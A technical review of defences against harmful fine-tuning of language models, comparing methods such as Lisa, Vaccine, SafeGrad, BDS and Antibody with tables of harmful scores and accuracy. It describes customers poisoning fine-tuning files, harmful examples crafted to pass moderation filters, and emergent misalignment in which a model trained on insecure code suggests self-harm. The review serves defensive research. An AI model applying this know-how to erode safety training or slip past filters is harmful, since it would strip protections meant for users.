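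Each run should last at least several cycles, since a shorter test would reveal little about a method that depends on switching back and forth. For a small file, this means shortening both states and retuning ρ. Undefended runs with the same number of user steps as Lisa would also be useful.

The customer's task should be hard enough that a model has to learn something from the file. SST-2 is too easy to reveal most losses, because a model can score above 95% on it even when a defence stops it learning. GSM8K is better, provided that fine-tuning without a defence raises the model's accuracy. Using at least 1,000 test problems would keep the standard error of each accuracy figure below 1.6 points, compared with up to 3.5 points for 200. If models trained with two defences reach different accuracies, the provider can adjust the strength of the defences until the models solve about the same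 number of problems, and then compare their harmful scores.

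## Combining alternation with other safeguards, or replacing it

At its default settings, Lisa prevents only about half of the damage when 30% of a customer's file is harmful. A provider can add a second safeguard to prevent some of the remaining damage, or use its safety data in a different way.

### Starting from a hardened model

Vaccine is a defence for the alignment stage. While the model trains on safe answers, Vaccine disturbs its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, so that it learns to answer safely even if later training shifts them. Lisa changes only the user fine-tuning stage, so a provider can use both. Huang and colleagues tested the combination on Llama2-7B with SST-2 and obtained these harmful scores:

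| Harmful ratio | Undefended | Vaccine alone | Lisa alone | Vaccine, then Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.6 | 26.6 | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| 5% | 49.1 | 48.5 | 36.6 | 30.3 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 52.7 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 36.2 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 53.0 | 43.6 | 37.6 |
| Average | 48.28 | 46.86 | 39.58 | 32.86 |

Vaccine alone lowers the score by eight points on a clean file and makes no measurable difference once the file contains harmful examples. When Lisa follows it, Vaccine lowers the score by six to eight points at every ratio, probably because Vaccine produces a safer starting model and Lisa then keeps training from erasing that advantage. Vaccine doesn't seem to slow the damage, because the score with both methods rises by 9.7 points between a clean file and one with 30% harmful examples, compared with 8.7 for Lisa alone. The combination lowers average accuracy by 0.78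 points compared with Lisa alone.

If this explanation is right, better alignment data could have the same effect as Vaccine, since any reduction in the aligned model's baseline harmfulness would persist through fine-tuning. A provider should measure the safety of the Vaccine-hardened model before adding Lisa, because in several of Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, Vaccine left models less safe than they were with no defence.

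### Filtering the file first

Huang and colleagues also removed everything a moderation model flagged in the user data, then trained on the rest with and without Lisa. The filter misses 7.71% of harmful examples, which gives the approximate counts in the last column.

| Harmful ratio | Undefended | Lisa alone | Filter alone | Filter, then Lisa | Harmful examples left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
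| 10% | 46.2 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 39 |
| 20% | 46.3 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 33.7 | 77 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 33.7 | 193 |
| 80% | 45.4 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 308 |
| 100% | 45.5 | 41.3 | 37.2 | 33.8 | 386 |
| Average | 45.92 | 39.92 | 39.08 | 34.18 | – |

The filter alone does about as well as Lisa alone, and it only has to classify each example once. Together they keep the harmful score close to 34 at every ratio. If the aligned baseline was again 33.9, the combination prevents nearly all of the damage. The two methods fit together well because Lisa copes with a few hundred harmful examples much better than with a few thousand, and the filter removes more than nine in ten. (The filter's lower score at 100% probably comes from the shorter run, since only 386 examples remain and 20 passes over them take about 1,500 steps.)

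These results probably overstate how well the filter works, because Huang and colleagues used the BeaverTails moderation model both to filter the file and to score the finished model's answers. Any harmful example that passes the filter has been classified as harmless by the moderation model. If the fine-tuned model learns to write similar answers, the harmful score won't count them either. A provider that tests a filter should score the answers with a different moderation model.

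Customers can also try to get around a filter. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that uses harmful examples written to pass moderation. A filter also doesn't catch harmless data that weakens refusals, so it makes sense to keep a second defence as well.

### Mixing the data instead of alternating

The simplest alternative to alternation is to add alignment examples to the customer's file and shuffle, as SafeInstr and VLGuard do. On SST-2, Huang and colleagues measured an average harmful score (lower is better) of 43.28 for VLGuard, 46.12 for BSO, which is plain alternation, and 39.58 for Lisa, which adds a proximal term to penalize movement. Alternation therefore beat mixing only when it included the proximal term. The comparison doesn't include mixing with such a penalty, which might do better still.

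VLGuard had the advantage of more alignment training in this test. One in six of its training examples came from the provider, compared with one in ten for BSO at 100/900. In the one-weight example, where 0 is best for alignment and 1 is best for user data, BSO ends at 0.94. Mixing the data at the same one-in-ten share would end at about 0.90, because the weight would no longer swing back and forth, and raising the share to one in six would lower the result to 0.83. Most of the difference in this example therefore comes from the larger share.

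The real model benefited more than this. At a harmful ratio of 10%, VLGuard scored 43.9. BSO scored 46.0 with half of its steps on alignment data, and needed to raise that share to 70% to reach 42.2. Safety examples seem to help more when they are spread evenly than when they come in long blocks, at least on this task.

On GSM8K the order reverses, and BSO was safer than VLGuard. Averaged over three models, BSO scored 46.47 and VLGuard 48.07, where lower is safer, and BSO was also slightly more accurate. Mistral-7B alone shows the same pattern, with mixing safer by 2.0 points on SST-2 and 3.9 on AG News, but less safe by 2.7 points on GSM8K. VLGuard may do worse on GSM8K because the model memorises its small alignment set and then learns little more from it. The GSM8K runs made 50 passes, so VLGuard showed the model the same 1,000 alignment examples 50 times, while BSO went through its 10,000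 examples only two and a half times.

Yi and colleagues, who developed SafeGrad, compared SafeInstr with Lisa, including Lisa's penalty. They gave each method 100 alignment examples and averaged the harmful scores over ratios from 5% to 25%.

| Model and task | Undefended | SafeInstr | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, SST-2 | 49.4 | 22.8 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, AG News | 42.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 |
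| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 33.2 | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 53.1 | 31.6 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 45.5 | 30.3 | 21.8 |

Neither method is consistently better. Over the three Gemma tasks their results are nearly equal, at 21.27 and 21.23. But these runs lasted 1,000 steps, which is a single cycle at Lisa's default split, so Lisa may never have returned to the alignment data after training on the customer's file. Mixing works the same way in a run of any length, and so does ALRIGHT, which picks a dataset at random before each step.

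### Interleaving against emergent misalignment

Mixing can also limit emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow field makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. The training examples can look harmless, so a moderation filter may not flag them.

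Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four such datasets of 5,400 examples each, covering insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They spread harmless examples from a general instruction dataset evenly through the training data, in amounts equal to 1, 5, 20 or 50% of the original dataset's size. A language model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to open-ended questions outside the field of the fine-tuning data.

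They chose the added examples either at random or by a score. To compute the score, they measured the loss on each example under the aligned model and under several models they had deliberately misaligned on other fields:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps examples with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating. A high score means that a misaligned model finds the answer much less likely than an aligned one does, so training on it should push against misalignment. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals. Kaczér and colleagues removed these because they made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

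The table averages their results over the four datasets.

| Examples added | Misaligned answers, random (%) | Misaligned answers, selected (%) | Incoherent answers, random (%) | Incoherent answers, selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 9.6 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 18.5 | 13.4 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 29.6 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 26.4 | 13.4 |

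Adding 270 examples (5%) removes most of the misalignment, even if they are chosen at random. Selection matters more for coherence, which gets worse as the provider adds more random examples. The larger Qwen2.5-32B needed more data. Adding 5% selected examples cut its misaligned answers from 30.3% to 4.5%, and adding 50% cut them to 0.3%. Each result comes from a single run.

Interleaving did not stop the models from learning the bad advice itself. With or without the added examples, about 52% of answers to medical questions were misaligned after training on the medical data. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a method that doesn't interfere with the customer's task. A provider that also wants to block the harmful task needs another safeguard.

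Pham and colleagues found that refusals of harmful instructions protect a model best, which seems to conflict with removing refusals. But they measured whether a model answers harmful requests, while the questions here are mostly harmless ones that a good model should answer. A provider worried about both problems probably needs both refusals of harmful instructions and examples without refusals.

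In another of their variants, the aligned model wrote new answers to the dataset's prompts, which replaced the original answers. On the 32B model, with 5% added, this gave about the same protection as random examples (5.1% misaligned answers against 5.2%) but reduced incoherent answers from 7.4% to 1.8%. If Lisa harmed the Llama chat model on clean files because the BeaverTails answers didn't match the model's own, letting the model write its own alignment data would avoid that problem, provided its answers are safe.

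Kaczér and colleagues also alternated batches of reinforcement learning on GSM8K with supervised batches of harmless examples. Accuracy was 91.3% with 5% added examples and 90.7% without them. So alternation doesn't have to interfere with a customer's reinforcement learning task, although they did not measure safety in this experiment.

### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

SafeGrad uses alignment data at every step. It computes the gradient of the user loss, g_user, and the gradient of an alignment loss, g_align, and checks whether they conflict. They conflict if their dot product is negative, which means that a small step to improve the customer's task would make the alignment loss worse. SafeGrad then replaces the user gradient with

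g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align.

SafeGrad removes the part of the user gradient that points against the alignment gradient, then adds the alignment gradient and updates the weights. For example, if g_align is (1, 0) and g_user is (−0.5, 1), their dot product is −0.5, so SafeGrad changes the user gradient to (0, 1), and the total becomes (1, 1). Adding the original gradients would give (0.5, 1), which makes the same progress on the customer's task but half as much on alignment.

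Yi and colleagues found that the conflict grows with the share of harmful data. The cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite, was 0.02 for clean data, −0.05 at a harmful ratio of 25% and −0.16 at 100%. These conflicts are weak. At −0.05, the projection removes a part only a twentieth as long as the user gradient. Adding the gradients without the projection would raise the alignment loss only if the user gradient were more than 20 times as long as the alignment gradient. That could happen early in training, when the model still fits the alignment data and the alignment gradient is tiny. Later, adding the alignment gradient at every step may matter more than the projection.

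The choice of alignment loss also matters. Ordinary supervised training only raises the probability of one target answer. SafeGrad instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each next token, it compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with those of the original aligned model:

KL = Σ p₀(token) log [p₀(token) / p(token)],

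where p₀ comes from the aligned model and p from the model in training. Each alignment example therefore carries far more information than its written answer does. This probably explains why SafeGrad needs so few examples. Its harmful score with 200 (3.9) was no better than with 20 (3.5). Copying the aligned model also means that SafeGrad can only preserve that model's behaviour, including any unsafe answers it already gives.

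On Gemma-3-4B with SST-2, SafeGrad's harmful score stayed between 3.3 and 4.4 as the harmful ratio rose from 5% to 25%, while Lisa's rose from 13.1 to 44.5. SafeGrad's average accuracy was 93.71%, compared with 94.29% without a defence. On GSM8K, the model trained with SafeGrad solved 66.2% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the undefended model. Replacing SafeGrad's KL loss with ordinary supervised loss raised its harmful score at a 20% harmful ratio from 4.4 to 11.7, still far below Lisa's 43.3.

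The same comparison includes PTST, a method that takes far fewer resources and uses no alignment data. The provider fine-tunes the model without a safety system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and adds one when deploying it. PTST averaged 11.7 on SST-2, compared with 32.8 for Lisa. A provider that controls the system prompt could easily try PTST first, and could combine it with any of the training methods.

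### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab object to defences that control only the average alignment loss. If the model improves slightly on many safety examples and gets much worse on a few, the average can look fine. They instead want to use what they call a chance constraint, which limits the share of examples that get noticeably worse.

Let Δᵢ be the increase in the loss on safety example i since the alignment stage. The constraint is that at most a share α of the examples may have Δᵢ greater than a threshold τ. Counting examples in this way gives no useful gradient, because the count jumps when an example crosses the threshold and otherwise stays constant. So they replace the count with a ramp that is never below it, and require

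average of max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0) ≤ α.

At each step, the method checks whether the ordinary user step would satisfy the constraint. If so, it leaves the step unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that would satisfy it, by subtracting a multiple of the constraint's gradient. When the model is exactly at the limit, this is SafeGrad's projection without the extra alignment gradient. If the model is already over the limit, the correction also pushes it back. If the model is well within the limit, the method allows some conflict between the user gradient and the constraint's gradient.

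The constraint targets rare failures less than its name suggests under the settings in their main experiments. With τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δᵢ, 0), so the constraint limits the average increase to 0.005, counting decreases as zero. Unlike with an ordinary average, improvements on some examples can't offset damage on others. But the correction's direction gives equal weight to the gradient of every example that gets worse, however much worse it gets. The guarantee also assumes exact gradients, while the program estimates them from ten safety examples at a time.

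### Penalising movement away from the alignment direction

AsFT restricts the direction in which the weights can move. As Entesari and Fazlyab describe it, AsFT splits the LoRA update into a part along an "alignment direction" and a part at right angles to it, and penalises only the second. For a unit vector d and an update Δ, such a penalty has the form

λ‖Δ − (d · Δ)d‖².

Unlike Lisa's proximal term, this penalty doesn't restrict movement along the alignment direction, which fits the evidence that the direction of a weight change can matter more than its size. But most of the change a model needs to learn a new task may also be perpendicular to the alignment direction. In that case the penalty acts much like a fixed anchor, which could explain why AsFT kept the harmful score low on GSM8K in Entesari and Fazlyab's tests but failed to learn the task.

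### Giving suspect examples less weight

Other methods try to reduce the influence of harmful examples. The Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), from Hu and colleagues, gives each user example a weight and learns the weights during training. At each step, the model trains on a batch of alignment data and a weighted batch of user data. BDS then raises the weight of user examples with loss below the weighted average and lowers the weight of those with loss above it.

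This works because the alignment data makes harmful answers harder to learn, so their loss stays high. Suppose two examples have equal weights and losses of 0.5 and 2.0. The average is 1.25, so the first gains weight and the second loses it. The model then trains more on the first, which widens the gap. A difficult but honest example can also have a high loss, so BDS may ignore the examples that would teach the customer's model the most. This problem didn't appear in the GSM8K results, where the model trained with BDS solved 18.3% of the problems and the undefended model solved 15.2%.

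On Llama2-7B with SST-2, BDS kept the harmful score between 1.1 and 1.8 at every ratio of harmful user data from 0 to 100%. The result at 100% is puzzling, because BDS then has no harmless user examples to give more weight. It can only shift weight among the harmful ones, towards the mildest, for instance. So part of its protection probably comes from training on alignment data at every step, which Lisa does in only a tenth of its steps. A run with the same alignment batches and equal weights for all user examples would help separate the effect of the alignment data from that of the weighting.

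Hu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the weights, so that a provider wouldn't have to relearn them for each customer. They trained it on SST-2 and applied it to AG News, where the harmful score was 2.8.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, instead use the model's own tendency to refuse. For each user example, they compare the probability of the customer's answer with that of a generic refusal:

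r = log p(answer | prompt) − log p(refusal | prompt).

An aligned model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get a low r. Antibody turns the scores in each batch into weights that add up to one. In a batch of two, with r = 2 for a harmless example and r = −2 for a harmful one, the weights at the simplest setting are 0.98 and 0.02. But if both examples are harmful and have the same score, each gets half the weight, and the model trains on them as usual. Length may also distort the scores, because a long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one. A detailed, harmless answer could therefore get a low score when compared with a one-line refusal, unless the program corrects for length.

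The weights depend on the model still recognising harmful requests, so Antibody also changes the alignment stage. It searches for model parameters around which the loss on harmful examples is nearly flat, so that those examples produce only small gradients later. It also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated step on harmful data. This requires harmful examples as well as safe ones.

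On Llama2-7B with GSM8K and a harmful ratio of 20%, the undefended score was 23.9. The flatness training reduced it to 13.0, the weights to 4.4 and the refusal training to 1.2. So the alignment stage provides much of the protection.

Antibody does much worse when the customer's task resembles the harmful data. On AlpacaEval, where the user examples are general instructions, its harmful score was 24.2, compared with 11.4 for Lisa. One explanation is that the refusal score separates harmful questions less cleanly from general questions than from film reviews. The AlpacaEval run was also the longest, at about 4,400 steps compared with 1,250 on the other tasks, so Antibody's weights had more time to go wrong. Lisa would have completed about four cycles instead of one if it kept its default schedule. Nguyen and colleagues ran this task only once.

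### Whether Lisa needs more data as the harmful ratio rises

Hu and colleagues claim, without testing it, that Lisa needs more alignment data as the harmful ratio rises. The claim is partly well founded, because Lisa gives every user example the same weight, and in their experiments its harmful score rose from 14.5 at a ratio of 5% to 39.1 at 20%.

The penalty can also help, even without alignment data during fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues used it alone, the harmful score rose only from 31.4 on a clean file to 34.1 at a harmful ratio of 30%, compared with a 19-point rise without a defence. However, accuracy fell to between 85 and 89%. A stronger penalty within Lisa might similarly make the model less sensitive to the harmful ratio with a smaller loss of accuracy, but the published sweep of ρ covers only a ratio of 10%.

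A filter is a crude form of weighting that gives suspect examples a weight of zero. In the experiment with the filter, Lisa's score stayed between 33.7 and 35.5 for ratios from 10 to 100%, with no additional alignment data. This supports the view that unweighted harmful examples are the problem, but also means a provider can solve this problem without replacing Lisa.

### How far to trust the comparisons

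SafeGrad, BDS and Antibody all beat Lisa by a wide margin in their developers' own tests. These are the harmful scores on SST-2 with 1,000 user examples, a fifth of them harmful:

| Method | Model | Undefended | Lisa | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Gemma-3-4B | 54.1 | 43.3 | 4.4 |
| BDS | Llama2-7B | 61.7 | 39.1 | 1.3 |
| Antibody | Llama2-7B | 36.3 | 22.9 | 1.5 |

Accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points within each row. Developers usually know how to tune their own method well and spend less time tuning the others. The runs also lasted only about one or two cycles at Lisa's default split. However, Tiansheng Huang, the first author of *Lisa*, also co-wrote SafeGrad, so at least that comparison had input from someone who knew Lisa well.

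Entesari and Fazlyab independently tested SafeGrad, AsFT and Antibody, but not BDS. In their tests, SafeGrad was safer than Lisa but prevented only about half the damage on SST-2 at a ratio of 10%. Antibody's alignment stage lowered the harmful score of Qwen 3.5 4B to 20.4, but fine-tuning on GSM8K with half the data harmful raised it to 51.9. When Entesari and Fazlyab applied their own constraint to the same Antibody-aligned model, the score rose only to 34.7. As with Vaccine and Lisa, a hardened model kept more of its safety when a suitable defence also controlled the fine-tuning.

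### Choosing a defence

Almost any provider should start with a filter, since it costs little and leaves less harmful data for Lisa to counteract. The filter also gives a rough estimate of the harmful ratio. If it flags half of a customer's file, the provider should reject the job or have someone review it, and doesn't need a training method to handle it. Results at harmful ratios of 50% or more therefore matter mainly for harmful data that filters can't recognise.

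For small files, mixing alignment data into the user's data is a better choice than alternating between them, because it needs no schedule and works even in a run of a few hundred steps. The provider could start with its own examples as a tenth to a sixth of the training set, including refusals and ordinary helpful answers, and adjust the share after testing.

Lisa suits providers that run long jobs, have thousands of alignment examples and lack the compute for a second gradient at every step. They should tune ρ on their hardest common task and compare Lisa with plain mixing at the same share of alignment data, because mixing may work just as well.

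A provider that can accept roughly twice the training time should try SafeGrad, especially if it has few safety examples or its customers bring difficult tasks. SafeGrad's KL loss makes sense only when the aligned model is already safe, so a provider with a poorly aligned model should improve that model first. BDS has the best published results and could require less compute, but a provider should reproduce those results on its own models before relying on the method.

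Hardening the model in the alignment stage makes most sense for a provider with many customers, because the provider only has to do it once for all of them. If a company lets customers write their own training loop, this is one of its few options, along with screening the data they upload and testing the finished model before hosting it.
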